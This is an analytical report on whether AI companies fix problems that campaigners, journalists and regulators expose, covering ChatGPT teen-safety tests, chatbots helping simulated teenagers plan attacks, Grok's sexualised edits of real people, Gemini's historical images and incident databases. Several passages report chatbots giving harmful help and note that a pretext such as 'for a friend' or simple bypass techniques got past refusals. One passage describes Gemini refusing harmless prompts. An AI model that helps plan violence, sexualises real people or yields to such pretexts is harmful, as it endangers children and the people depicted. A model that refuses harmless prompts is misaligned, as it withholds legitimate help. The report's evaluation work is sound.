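If Kumma still failed in one out of ten long conversations, testers who held five would have a 59% chance of seeing no failures (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). They would need to hold 29 to bring that chance below 5%. Kumma's change from hour-long explicit talk to cutting the subject off is too large to be luck, but testers could easily have missed a small remaining failure rate.

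The next round of tests would be much easier to compare with the last if the researchers started with a fixed set of questions and reported the number of attempts and failures for each toy. They could still improvise afterwards, which is how they found the problems with the bear.

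## Repeated tests of chatbots by campaign and monitoring groups

PIRG improvised most of its conversations with toys, so its results are hard to compare from year to year. The Center for Countering Digital Hate wrote a fixed list of 60 prompts to test ChatGPT for *Fake Friend* in 2025, with 20 each on self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and drugs and alcohol. It printed them all in an appendix, which allowed journalists to repeat the test. A Seattle radio newsroom soon confirmed some of the findings, according to KIRO 7's *Tech Talk*. OpenAI could also read the prompts, and could have blocked those 60 within hours if it had wanted only to avoid another bad headline.

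### GPT-4o against GPT-5

*Fake Friend* covered GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5 that August and promised it was safer. In October the Center sent 120 prompts to each model. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-4o gave 52 harmful answers (43%) and GPT-5 gave 63 (53%). According to Better Internet for Kids' *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate* (2026), the notes of a briefing for European online-safety groups, the prompts were the *Fake Friend* questions, so each model presumably got all 60 questions twice.

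The gap is 9.2 percentage points. To see how easily luck could produce it, treat the two sets of answers as independent samples. Together the models gave 115 harmful answers out of 240, or 47.9%, so the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.479 × 0.521 × (1/120 + 1/120)) ≈ 0.064

The gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors. Two equally harmful models would differ by at least that much around 15% of the time, and the true difference could plausibly range from GPT-5 being 3 points better to 22 points worse. GPT-5 showed no sign of improvement on these questions, but the test is weak evidence that it had become more dangerous. The Center was more confident in its statement, which MLex summarised as finding "significantly more harmful responses". In October 2026 the Center's chief executive was still telling New York City Council members that the newer model had done worse, according to Newsroom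 America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

A count of the prompts on which the models disagreed would be more informative than the totals. If they disagreed on 61 of the 120, about as many as chance would produce, the gap between their totals is still 1.4 standard errors. If they disagreed on only 31, with GPT-5 worse on 21 and GPT-4o worse on 10, the gap rises to 2.0 standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance. Quinn reports in *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* that GPT-5 answered some prompts that GPT-4o had refused, but doesn't say how many, or how often the reverse happened.

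It is unclear why GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers fell from 53% in the summer to 43% in October. The Center's researchers had used a version labelled "latest" in the summer, and OpenAI may have updated it since, or the graders may have become more lenient. GPT-5's score is almost identical to the summer figure, so comparing it with *Fake Friend* would suggest that nothing had changed. Follow-up offers, where the chatbot suggests another step at the end of its answer, changed even more. In the summer they appeared in 47% of GPT-4o's harmful answers. Quinn reports that in October GPT-4o encouraged the user to continue in only 9% of conversations, against 99% for GPT-5. The two rounds may not have counted these offers in the same way, but the gap between 9% and 99% within one round is far too large to be chance, which makes it a firmer finding than the one that made the headlines.

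The prompts had been public for two months when the Center announced its October results, and GPT-5 still failed on about half of them. Even a patch for only those prompts would have lowered that figure, so OpenAI had apparently not blocked them, let alone fixed the wider problem, at least in the version the Center tested.

### The app and the developer interface

In a statement to The Guardian, which Landymore relays, OpenAI said the Center had tested GPT-5 through the developer interface and not through ChatGPT, which has more guardrails. The company added that the results did not reflect changes from early October: an updated GPT-5, automatic routing of some conversations to safer models, and parental controls. The point about timing is fair, because OpenAI launched the updated model on 3 October, 11 days before the Center's statement. OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations* reports a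 65–80% fall in unwanted responses on the company's own new mental-health tests.

The point about the interface is weaker, because the Center had already compared the ChatGPT app with the developer interface for GPT-4o. Its researchers held long conversations in the app, using three accounts registered to 13-year-olds, and also sent each prompt 20 times through the developer interface. Of the 60 prompts, 45 led to a harmful answer in the app, but only 36 did through the developer interface, despite the repeated attempts. This result doesn't support the idea that the app was safer, although testers there could build up context and get round a refusal by saying that the question was for a friend.

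In September 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate also tested GPT-5 in the app for its Dublin experiment, and reported 20 of the harmful answers it found. This test came before the October changes, so it doesn't show whether they worked. Other companies' apps can be permissive too. In a 2026 Canadian audit, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy found harmful response rates that ranged from under 2% on the most resistant developer system to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer one. But a company that wants outsiders to test the app has little reason to object when they use the developer interface instead, because only that interface lets them send 1,200 prompts without typing each one.

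### Ten chatbots and violent attacks

In their March 2026 study, the Center and CNN compared ten chatbots from different companies. Researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and tested each chatbot on 18 scenarios, which included school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. They planted clues to the user's intentions, such as racist remarks. The tests took place in November and December 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The researchers analysed 720 responses.

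On average, the chatbots gave practical help in about 75% of responses and discouraged violence in 12%. Eight of the ten helped more than half the time, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. The exceptions were Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude. The more cautious of the two refused only 68% of requests, according to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, encouraged violence seven times.

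Claude accounts for most of the 12%, with about 55 of the roughly 86 responses that discouraged the user. That is 76% of Claude's 72 responses. The other nine chatbots together discouraged the user in roughly 31 of 648 responses, or under 5%.

Each chatbot gave 72 responses, so Perplexity's 100% and Meta's 97% are too close to rank. The gap between Claude and the others is too large to be luck, and it makes it hard for competitors to argue that nobody knows how to do better. All the scenarios involved violence, so the test didn't measure whether Claude also refuses harmless questions.

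Meta told CNN that it had taken steps "to fix the issue identified", and Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced new models. OpenAI also called the study "flawed and misleading". Repeating the same 18 scenarios would test these statements, but no one seems to have published a repeat by early December 2026. When the Center tested ChatGPT again that November, the Center returned to self-harm and eating disorders.

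### ChatGPT for Teens, before and after

Common Sense Media has rated ChatGPT more harshly over time. According to PBS, it rated the product "moderate risk" in the summer of 2025. It changed this to "high risk" that October and to "unacceptable" in October 2026. The latest rating comes from *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's testing arm. The Institute warns that it has added harder tests since 2025, so the harsher rating doesn't mean that ChatGPT got worse. The Institute also merged two assessments into one, and it had already rated ChatGPT's mental-health support "unacceptable" in November 2025.

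A comparison within the 2026 assessment is much better evidence. The Institute tested ChatGPT's teen accounts in July and early August, before OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published on the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky welcomed the idea of a separate teen experience but asked for evidence that it worked. Their colleagues then gathered evidence by running the earlier prompts again on the same kinds of accounts between 25 August and 28 September.

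Three psychiatrists first reviewed 390 mental-health prompts and decided that 201 called for a crisis resource. Testers then recorded what each reply contained.

| Replies to the 201 crisis prompts | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
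| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

With 201 prompts in each round, the three-point fall in replies that gave any resource is less than one standard error, so it may be due to chance. The ten-point fall in replies that gave a hotline and the seven-point rise in those that mentioned a trusted adult are each more than two standard errors. ChatGPT seems to have moved from referring teenagers to services towards referring them to their parents and teachers.

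Changes on particular subjects were much bigger than the averages. ChatGPT named a hotline in 63% of replies about depression before the launch and 3% afterwards. The share rose from 4% to 58% for substance use and fell from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm. A group that tested only depression and a group that tested only substance use would therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the replies had improved. The Institute's clinicians also judged that much of the advice itself was sound, and in places better than in the summer.

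If OpenAI was responding to its critics, one of its changes may have been an overcorrection. In October 2025 Common Sense Media complained that ChatGPT often ended its replies with a question, such as whether the user wanted more help. The Center had made a similar complaint about GPT-5. In the Institute's tests, the share of crisis replies that ended with a question fell from 28% to 2%. But many of the old questions had been safety checks that clinicians ask for good reason, such as whether the teenager was feeling faint. The replies still invited the teenager to keep chatting, but in statements instead of questions.

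The Institute found that other changes had little practical effect. OpenAI had updated its written rules so that ChatGPT would not imply to under-18s that it has feelings. On 168 prompts about friendship and feelings, most replies after the launch were functionally identical to the earlier ones, and several were nearly word for word the same. OpenAI had also announced reminders for pupils who try to avoid doing their homework. These appeared in 91% of the Institute's runs with the tutoring mode switched off, but ChatGPT still completed the assignment in all 80 runs, compared with about 80% before the launch. This is close to what Meyer and Rowan meant by decoupling, although OpenAI may simply not have finished the work, since it released some of the announced features more than four weeks late.

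OpenAI objected that the tests did not reflect how its teen safeguards work, according to Bot Mutiny. The Institute concedes that it did not measure how often its graders agreed with one another, and that OpenAI might have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the teen settings may not explain every difference. It also ran no other chatbot through the same two rounds, so there is no comparison group. This limits what the test can show about why the product changed, though it hardly matters to a parent who wants to know how the product behaves now.

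### Alerts to parents

In September 2025, OpenAI introduced alerts that tell a parent when a teenager's conversation suggests a crisis. A month later, Common Sense Media found that the alerts often arrived more than 24 hours late. In the summer of 2026, the Institute received two alerts from an account on which it ran 990 prompts over several weeks. One came three hours late and the other three days late. After the launch, it received two more from a similar account, both within the hour. The alerts may have become faster, but four is a very small sample.

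The Institute set up more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent, and had testers describe suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour. None of the conversations triggered an alert, and the Institute inferred that the system responds to history built up over time rather than to the severity of a single conversation.

After reviewing a draft, OpenAI offered another explanation: the accounts had to be linked for about three hours before alerts would work. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that, so it kept its conclusion. OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help pages, so the test led to a small improvement in how the feature is described to parents.

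In November 2026 the Center published *Safety Not Found*, for which it also simulated child users. ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all cases, according to Newsroom America. Two groups found the same gap within two months, which is more persuasive than either result alone, unless the three-hour rule affected both tests.

The Center's main result in 2026, that 41% of answers were harmful, is probably not safe evidence of improvement on the 53% in *Fake Friend*. The 53% came from a developer interface with no user account, while in 2026 the researchers tested how ChatGPT treats a child. Simple bypass techniques also doubled the share of harmful answers, and the Center has no equivalent figure for 2025. With little extra effort, the Center could have checked for improvement by running the original 60 prompts again, 20 times each, alongside its new test.

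### What else was pressing on OpenAI

Campaigners were one of several sources of pressure behind any improvements in ChatGPT since 2025. Bot Mutiny links the launch of ChatGPT for Teens to a series of teenage suicides and to wider concern about young people's use of chatbots. Bereaved parents had also sued. In May 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate called for large chatbots to be placed under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. By September the EU had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", according to the invitation to the Center's *Regulating ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2026). Services in that tier must assess their own risks and pay for an independent audit every year. If those audits look closely at how ChatGPT treats teenagers, the designation may matter more than any single campaign report. It is unclear how much the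 Center's research contributed to the designation, since ChatGPT's large number of users was reason enough for it.

### Election questions and false news claims

In 2023, two European nonprofits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, asked Microsoft's Bing Chat about elections in Switzerland and two German states. Around a third of its answers contained factual errors, including wrong election dates and invented scandals about candidates. The groups told Microsoft, which announced that it would address the problems. They sampled the chatbot's answers again a month later and found that little had changed.

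A month is little time to retrain a model but enough to add a filter. Microsoft later blocked many election questions outright, but AI Forensics found in 2024 that it did so inconsistently, with large differences between languages. Blocking prevents true answers as well as false ones, and it doesn't protect voters who ask in a language where it is rarely applied. Researchers were still examining such gaps in September 2026, when the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) assessed six leading models on American voting procedures. That study covered a different country and a wider set of models, so it can't show what happened to Microsoft's fix.

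NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, has repeated its test far more often. In 2024 it began testing ten chatbots each month on a new set of ten false claims. It presents each claim as an innocent question, as a leading question, and as a request for help spreading it. The chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of responses in August 2024 and 35% a year later, so NewsGuard announced that the rate had nearly doubled.

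A drop in refusals explains part of that rise. The chatbots declined to answer 31% of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025, probably because most of them could search the web for recent news by then. The share of answers that were false rose from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. The share of all prompts that got a correct answer also rose, from 51% to 65%. A chatbot that refuses fewer prompts can therefore look more dangerous even as it becomes more useful.

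Even on the more favorable reading, after a year of monthly tests the chatbots were no more reliable when they answered. But NewsGuard withheld the individual scores for most of that year, so a company that did badly had little to fear from its customers. *Gender Shades*, by contrast, had named Microsoft, IBM and Megvii in its results.

### Comparing the methods

Companies can't prepare for the false claims NewsGuard tests if those claims began circulating only last week, so a better score would probably reflect a broad improvement. But some months' claims will be harder than others, and NewsGuard can't easily separate that from a change in the chatbots. The Center's fixed prompts keep the difficulty constant, but the risk of a narrow patch or of training on the test grows with every year the list is public. The Institute largely avoided both problems in 2026 by running identical prompts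 only weeks apart and not publishing its first results until the second round was over.

In each of the chatbot tests where the method is known, people graded the answers. For *Fake Friend*, one researcher labelled each answer, a second checked the labels, and a third helped to settle disagreements. All three worked for the campaign, and the criterion "could result in unsafe behavior" leaves a lot to judgement. The prompts also vary, and one asks whether skin-picking delays healing, which a nurse would answer without hesitation. The Institute's testers had less to judge, since they could simply check whether a reply named a hotline. The Institute brought in outside clinicians for the harder question of whether the advice was good.

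When a group publishes its prompts, as the Center did in 2025, others can repeat the test. If the group also published every answer with its label, they could check the grading. For GPT-4o and GPT-5, this would show how many prompts led to answers with different labels, and so whether the Center's headline was justified. Some answers are too dangerous to publish, but a group could release only the labels or give researchers the full set on request.

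Telling companies about findings before publication helped the groups that did it. The Institute learned about the three-hour rule because it had shown OpenAI a draft, and AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics could test Microsoft's promise because they had told the company about the errors before their study ended. The methods section of *Fake Friend* does not describe any advance notice.

Slow publication causes more trouble. The Center and CNN finished testing in December 2025 but didn't publish until March, when Google and OpenAI could truthfully reply that they had new models. If the researchers had rerun a few scenarios on those models in the week before publication, readers would have known whether the new models did any better.

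## Case reports of viral failures, and what incident databases add

No one is responsible for checking whether a company has fixed the problem after a viral AI failure. But journalists, campaigners and regulators returned to five well-known failures often enough to show what became of the first response. All five made headlines around the world, so we can't infer from them how companies usually respond. Researchers have turned to databases of AI incidents to study that.

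### Google Photos and the missing gorillas

In 2015 the software developer Jacky Alciné found that Google's new Photos app had labelled pictures of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised and stopped using the label. An engineer said the company was also working on longer-term fixes.

Two news organisations later tested whether Google Photos could find gorillas. WIRED's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) describes searches of 40,000 images, and The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) describes a similar test with 44 images.

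| Search in Google Photos | 2018 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gorilla | No results | No results |
| Chimpanzee | No results | No results |
| Monkey | No results | No results |
| Baboon | Found | No results |
| Orangutan | Found | No results |

The app found most other animals in both tests, and Google confirmed both times that it was blocking the labels on purpose. The block had lasted at least eight years and had apparently grown, since the only primates Google Photos could still find in 2023 were lemurs. A Google spokesman told The New York Times that the benefit of labelling apes and monkeys "does not outweigh the risk of harm".

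Margaret Mitchell, who later co-founded Google's Ethical AI group, supported removing the label, at least for a while. She argued that people seldom need to search for gorillas and that another mistake would repeat a racist insult. Removing the label seems reasonable for the first year or two, but it is harder to defend as a permanent measure because it hides the fault without repairing it. Two former employees blamed the fault on training data with too few photos of Black people, and said too few staff had tried the feature before its release. Google says it has since diversified its data. But while the labels are blocked, outsiders can't use the app to check whether it still confuses people with apes.

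Some indirect evidence suggests that the technology improved. When reporters showed a photo of a gorilla to Google Lens, a tool for searching with pictures, it found other photos of gorillas but did not name the animal. Google's software could apparently recognise a gorilla by 2023, but the company was still unwilling to risk using the label.

The block did little for Google's other image products. AlgorithmWatch's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* describes a 2020 test in which Google's image labelling identified an infrared thermometer in a dark-skinned hand as a "gun". The experience may have improved Google's testing more than its products. According to a single unnamed person who worked at Google, the company's Nest security camera mistook some Black people for animals during internal tests, and the company fixed this before customers got the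 feature. Google had failed to make this kind of check in 2015.

Apple seems to have followed Google's cautious approach. In 2023, its photo app couldn't find most primates either, except where the word "gorilla" appeared in the picture, as on a roll of Gorilla Tape. Apple declined to comment. Amazon's app, however, returned a variety of primates for "gorilla". The 2023 results may be out of date, since Google has added its Gemini models to Photos search.

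### Gemini's historical images

In February 2024 Google gave its Gemini chatbot a feature for generating pictures of people. It had tuned the feature to show a range of people, so that a request for football players wouldn't produce players of a single ethnicity. About three weeks later, users noticed that Gemini was also doing this in historical images, including when asked for a German soldier in 1943 or a medieval British king, according to NBC Los Angeles. Critics including Elon Musk called Google "woke", and the company paused the feature a day after complaints surged (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*).

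The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave two causes in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that the tuning had not accounted for prompts where showing a range of people was plainly wrong, and that the model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. No campaign group had forced the company into this overcorrection. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned.

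Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people about six months later, first for paying customers using English. In *New in Gemini*, Google credits technical improvements, better sets of test prompts and exercises in which staff tried to provoke failures. The feature also ran on a new image model, Imagen 3, whose technical report, *Imagen 3* (2024), describes experiments on safety and responsibility. This response went much deeper than blocking the word "gorilla", because Google explained the fault, kept the feature off while working on it, and then restored it.

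However, the evidence that the repair worked comes mainly from Google. Independent testers would have trouble repeating some of the original prompts because the new version doesn't make photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, which presumably rules out George Washington but not an unnamed soldier. Google also changed the model, the tests and the rules at once, so a better picture of a Viking wouldn't show which change had helped.

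The failure still had political consequences almost a year after the feature was relaunched. In July 2025, the White House (2025) issued an executive order on which AI models federal agencies may buy. The order cited, as one of its reasons, a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. It attributes such errors to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy, whereas Raghavan had described a narrower mistake, in which a sensible aim was applied without an exception for history. A viral failure can therefore lead to a lasting rule for every supplier, but the rule may assume a different cause from the one the engineers tried to fix.

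### Health answers in Google's AI Overviews

In May 2024, Google began placing summaries called AI Overviews above its search results in the United States. Users soon shared answers that recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks. Within weeks of the launch, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, responded with a list of changes, including better detection of nonsensical questions, less use of jokes and forum posts as sources, and tighter conditions for showing summaries on health. In addition to these general changes, Google removed individual answers.

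In January 2026 The Guardian reported that Google's summaries were still giving misleading health information. The newspaper's investigation used expert reviewers, so it was closer to a failure demonstration than the pizza jokes had been. When asked for the normal range for liver blood tests, Google gave numbers without accounting for the patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. According to The Independent, experts warned that seriously ill people might think their results were normal and skip a follow-up appointment.

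Google then removed the summaries for two queries, "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" and the same question about liver function tests (LFTs). Android Authority noted that the removal covered specific phrases, not health searches as a whole. *Google removes some AI health summaries after investigation finds “dangerous” flaws* reports that the Guardian still got a summary when it reworded the queries as "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range". Vanessa Hebditch of the British Liver Trust called this a big worry because readers could easily miss that the numbers might not apply to their own test. Summaries also remained for other examples the newspaper had sent to Google.

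This evidence suggests that Google had made a narrow patch. But *Google removes AI Overviews for certain medical queries* reports that the reworded queries no longer produced summaries when its reporter tried them hours later, on the day The Guardian's story appeared. Two days after the story, Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that the two original queries still produced none.

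Google might have made a broader change that took a few hours to reach everyone, or it might equally have read the story and added the new phrases to its list. Search results also vary between users and from hour to hour, so the summaries might have been missing by chance. Testing a third set of wordings that no newspaper had printed would have shown whether Google had made a broad change or only lengthened its list.

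Google wouldn't say which it had done. According to Thurrott's *Google Turns Off Some AI Overviews Following Reports of “Dangerous” Medical Information*, it told The Guardian that it doesn't comment on individual removals and that it works on "broad improvements" where summaries lack context. Removing the summaries for the two phrases was probably right, since a missing summary is safer than a misleading one. But the search page still offered to answer the same question in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Unless Google had also corrected AI Mode, a patient who clicked through could get an answer with the same fault.

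The two episodes suggest that Google's 2024 repairs worked better on absurd answers than on plausible ones. A filter for nonsensical questions catches one about how many rocks to eat, but not a sensible one about liver tests. The answer about liver tests was wrong because of what it left out, and neither a filter nor an ordinary reader would easily notice the omission.

### Grok's sexualised images of real people

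Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into the social network X. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any posted picture with Grok. Users began replying to photographs of women and girls, asking Grok to show them in bikinis or even less clothing, and Grok posted the edited pictures publicly.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from the 4.6 million images Grok had posted in that time, and scaled up. The larger figure is statistically solid, because nearly two-thirds of the sample counted as sexualised. The smaller one rests on around 100 images:

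23,000 ÷ 4,600,000 × 20,000 = 100

With so few, sampling error alone is about 20% either way, which gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. Judging a person's age from a picture adds uncertainty. The Center also counted images of people in swimwear and didn't examine the prompts, so the three million include some pictures of invented people and some that the subject had asked for. Its estimate is a good measure of how much sexualised material Grok was posting, but it doesn't show how many people were victims.

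On 9 January 2026, X restricted image generation through Grok's replies to paying subscribers, though people could still use the separate Grok app without paying. The British government called the change insulting because it turned the abuse into a premium service. On 14 January, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures to show real people in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers. It also said it would block such images in countries where they are illegal.

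Guardian reporters soon found that the separate app would still turn photographs of fully clothed women into videos of them stripping to bikinis, and they were able to post the results on X. Reuters then ran the most systematic check, in which nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another and asked Grok for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not agreed. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January.

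The rate fell from 82% to 67%, or about 1.6 standard errors if the requests were independent, so the drop may be due to chance. Rival chatbots refused the same kind of request, so a general fix was presumably available. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer posting images in the volume it had at New Year. X had therefore stopped the most visible part of the failure, but the same model was still producing similar images in private.

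The Center published its estimate on 22 January, eight days after X announced its second, wider set of limits, so the estimate can't have caused them. Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation that Monday, and California's attorney general opened another two days later, the same day X announced the wider limits. The timing strongly suggests that pressure from regulators led to the limits, though regulators were reacting to what users and journalists had already exposed. The estimate may have had more influence on the European Commission, which opened its own investigation four days after the estimate appeared and can fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. However, officials had already been demanding documents from the company for weeks.

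### Character.AI and under-18s

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbot characters. The company announced new warnings and a pop-up directing users to a suicide-prevention line. It also said it had hired people to lead its safety and content-policy work, as well as more safety engineers. Two families in Texas sued that December, and the company introduced a separate, more restricted model for teenagers.

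In September 2025 ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two American groups that campaign on children's safety, published a study testing the result. Adults used accounts registered to children and logged 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours, about one every four and a half minutes. The groups chose the characters and decided what counted as harmful, so another tester might have got a different rate, but a product with a working teenage mode should have a much lower one.

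On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Open-ended chat was the company's main product, so this was a far larger concession than a new filter. Until the ban took effect, under-18s would be limited to two hours of chat a day. The company would also introduce age checks. Teenagers could still make stories and videos with the characters.

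The study was one of several pressures on Character.AI. More families had sued in September, and the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from Character.AI and six other companies. California had passed a law on companion chatbots in mid-October, and two senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors the day before Character.AI announced its ban on teenage chat. The company cited recent news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits probably had the most influence, because they threatened damages and had been running for a year. In May 2025 a federal judge had refused to dismiss Garcia's case, and had declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Kentucky sued Character.AI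 the same week, so the ban hadn't ended its legal trouble.

How well the ban protects teenagers depends on how accurately the company can tell their age. Character.AI's chatbot encouraged violence seven times in tests that the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN ran in November and December 2025, both before and after the ban's deadline. Those replies raise concerns about the chatbot's content, but they don't show whether a 13-year-old could still reach it. A proper test would open a few dozen accounts with false adult birth dates, write as a teenager would, and count how many accounts the system moved out of open-ended chat and how quickly. It would also include some real adults, since an age check can lock them out by mistake.

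### How typical are these cases?

The company acted in all five cases, and in three it withdrew or restricted a feature within about two weeks of the story spreading widely. Recorded responses are much rarer in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm from AI. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025, which were covered by 4,743 reports. Since 2023 the database's editors had been marking reports that contained a response from the developer or the organisation using the system. Only 48 incidents (5%) had a report marked this way.

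Richards and colleagues found that most of the marked reports didn't fit the database's definition of a response, which is a public, official acknowledgement by the party allegedly responsible. These reports instead described what victims, parents or legislators had done, or quoted a spokesperson whom a journalist had approached. Some of the spokespeople blamed others. When Sports Illustrated ran articles under the names of invented writers, its publisher blamed an outside supplier.

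Just five reports were official and proactive. The paper gives the total inconsistently, as 64 reports in one place and 163 in another. The larger number must be right, or nearly so, because the paper also states that 97% of the marked reports failed to meet the definition. Five out of 163 leaves 97%, while five out of 64 would leave 92%. (A third figure, 638, covers every report attached to the 48 incidents, marked or not.)

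The five include a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016, and an incident report on a security robot that ran into a toddler in a shopping centre. Richards and colleagues judged that the companies promised to learn but said nothing about what they were learning or would do differently. That is too harsh on Google, at least. The judgement fits the short statement on X that the paper discusses, which contained no apology for Gemini's historical images, but Raghavan's post two days later apologised and explained both causes.

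The 5% therefore measures how often editors marked a response, not how often companies responded. A company can apologise, block a label and change its training without an editor marking any of it. The database also depends on news reports, almost all in English, and a handful of volunteers have submitted many of them. It can still be used to compare kinds of incident. Incidents in which one known organisation had both built and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with marked responses. Those in which nobody knew who was responsible, mostly deepfakes, made up 9% of the database and 29% of the incidents with marked responses.

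This pattern mostly reflects what the database's editors marked as a response, rather than companies responding less when they are publicly identified. When there was no company to approach, the recorded responses came from other people. After pupils at a New Jersey high school circulated fake nude images of classmates, for example, the database recorded 21 responses, including a parents' campaign, a police investigation and a bill in Congress.

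A more useful finding is that companies' responses varied with who was harmed. Microsoft wrote a blog post after Tay insulted the public, but opened an investigation within a month when another of its products harmed an organisation. When users were the victims and a large technology company had both built and run the system, the more substantial responses tended to come after a regulator or legislator applied existing law. The evidence rests on a few incidents, and Richards and colleagues call it tentative. The pattern fits the Grok and Character.AI cases, where the larger concessions came once governments and courts were involved. It fits the Gemini case poorly, since Google paused that feature in a day with no apparent involvement from a regulator.

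They also found no response from large developers when another business had deployed their language model. Eight months after the data ended, OpenAI suspended FoloToy, the maker of the Kumma bear. The suspension shows that a developer can act quickly when a report names it as the supplier.

### Why denial looks so rare

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) took 9,705 entries, each represented by one news article, from three incident collections. They used a language model to list every action reported after the incident. The model found none in 2,803 entries. It sorted the rest into types of response, giving each entry up to five labels. A formatting error removed nine entries, leaving 6,893.

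The most common label was an investigation of the incident. Denial, which here includes refusing to act and staying silent about a known harm, received 288 of 23,994 labels:

288 ÷ 23,994 ≈ 1.2%

But most records carry three or four labels, and a record can carry the denial label only once. The denial label appears on 288 of 6,893 records, or about 4.2%, with a range of 3.3% to 4.4% across the three collections. This share is the better measure of how often a company denied or avoided a problem, though it is still a large underestimate.

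The largest gap is cases where the company never replied, because newspapers report a company that says "we did nothing wrong" but seldom write about one that says nothing. The public learned that OpenAI had not answered 19 of 20 reports from the Dublin experiment only because the people who sent them kept count. Such cases would also tend to fall among the 2,803 entries with no reported action, which the model never classified. Some of those articles don't describe a real AI incident, but if a company had ignored a problem it knew about in a tenth of them, adding those 280 would nearly double the count, to 568 out of 7,173 records, or 8%.

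The instructions to the model lower the count further. The researchers asked it for steps taken to contain, investigate, repair or otherwise respond to an incident, and a flat refusal to do anything doesn't fit that request well. They also meant to count a company's defence in court as litigation, not denial. Another rule excludes companies that dispute the technical claims while making corrections. Amazon's argument over the right threshold for face recognition would be a borderline case. Each entry is based on the first article linked to it, so a denial made a week later is not recorded.

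A few errors are in the opposite direction. The model labelled one record as denial because an executive, interrupted by a protester at an event, replied, "I heard your protest, thank you." The classification prompt listed the categories without defining them, so it didn't specify what counted as denial. Two human annotators using the same prompt agreed with each other somewhat less than either did with the model. The model's labels are therefore about as consistent as human labels would be, though they may still be wrong. These errors don't come close to offsetting the missing cases of silence.

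### A recorded response may not be a working one

Neither study measures whether a response worked, as Popchanovska and colleagues say repeatedly. Their labels cover announced plans as well as completed actions. In a check of 375 statements that the model had extracted, 87% were faithful to the article. Most of the unfaithful ones had lost a hedge or an attribution, as when "the company said it had fixed the problem" becomes "the company fixed the problem". Such errors make it harder to tell whether a company fixed a problem or only said it would.

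A restriction label can also refer to a change that had another cause, or that another company made. One record concerns *Fake Friend*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's study of ChatGPT. The model labeled the study as having led to a restriction because the article mentioned that ChatGPT would answer personal questions more cautiously and remind users to take breaks. Popchanovska and colleagues read the article more closely and found that it presented these changes as a response to broader criticism. Another record, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely called a murderer, has a restriction label because its article also mentioned that Apple had suspended a news summary tool. Adding up such labels would credit critics with changes they hadn't caused.

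A greater difficulty is that a record can miss what a company did later. The technology site CNET published AI-written articles full of errors, and corrected more than half of them. According to one collection's record, CNET's owner paused the articles. According to another, based on a later story, CNET told staff in January that it would stop using the tool, but was preparing to use it again in February. Both records are accurate, but a researcher who had only the first would count the pause as a lasting withdrawal. Similarly, one record about Character.AI lists the safety staff it hired after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, but not the far more important ban on open-ended chat.

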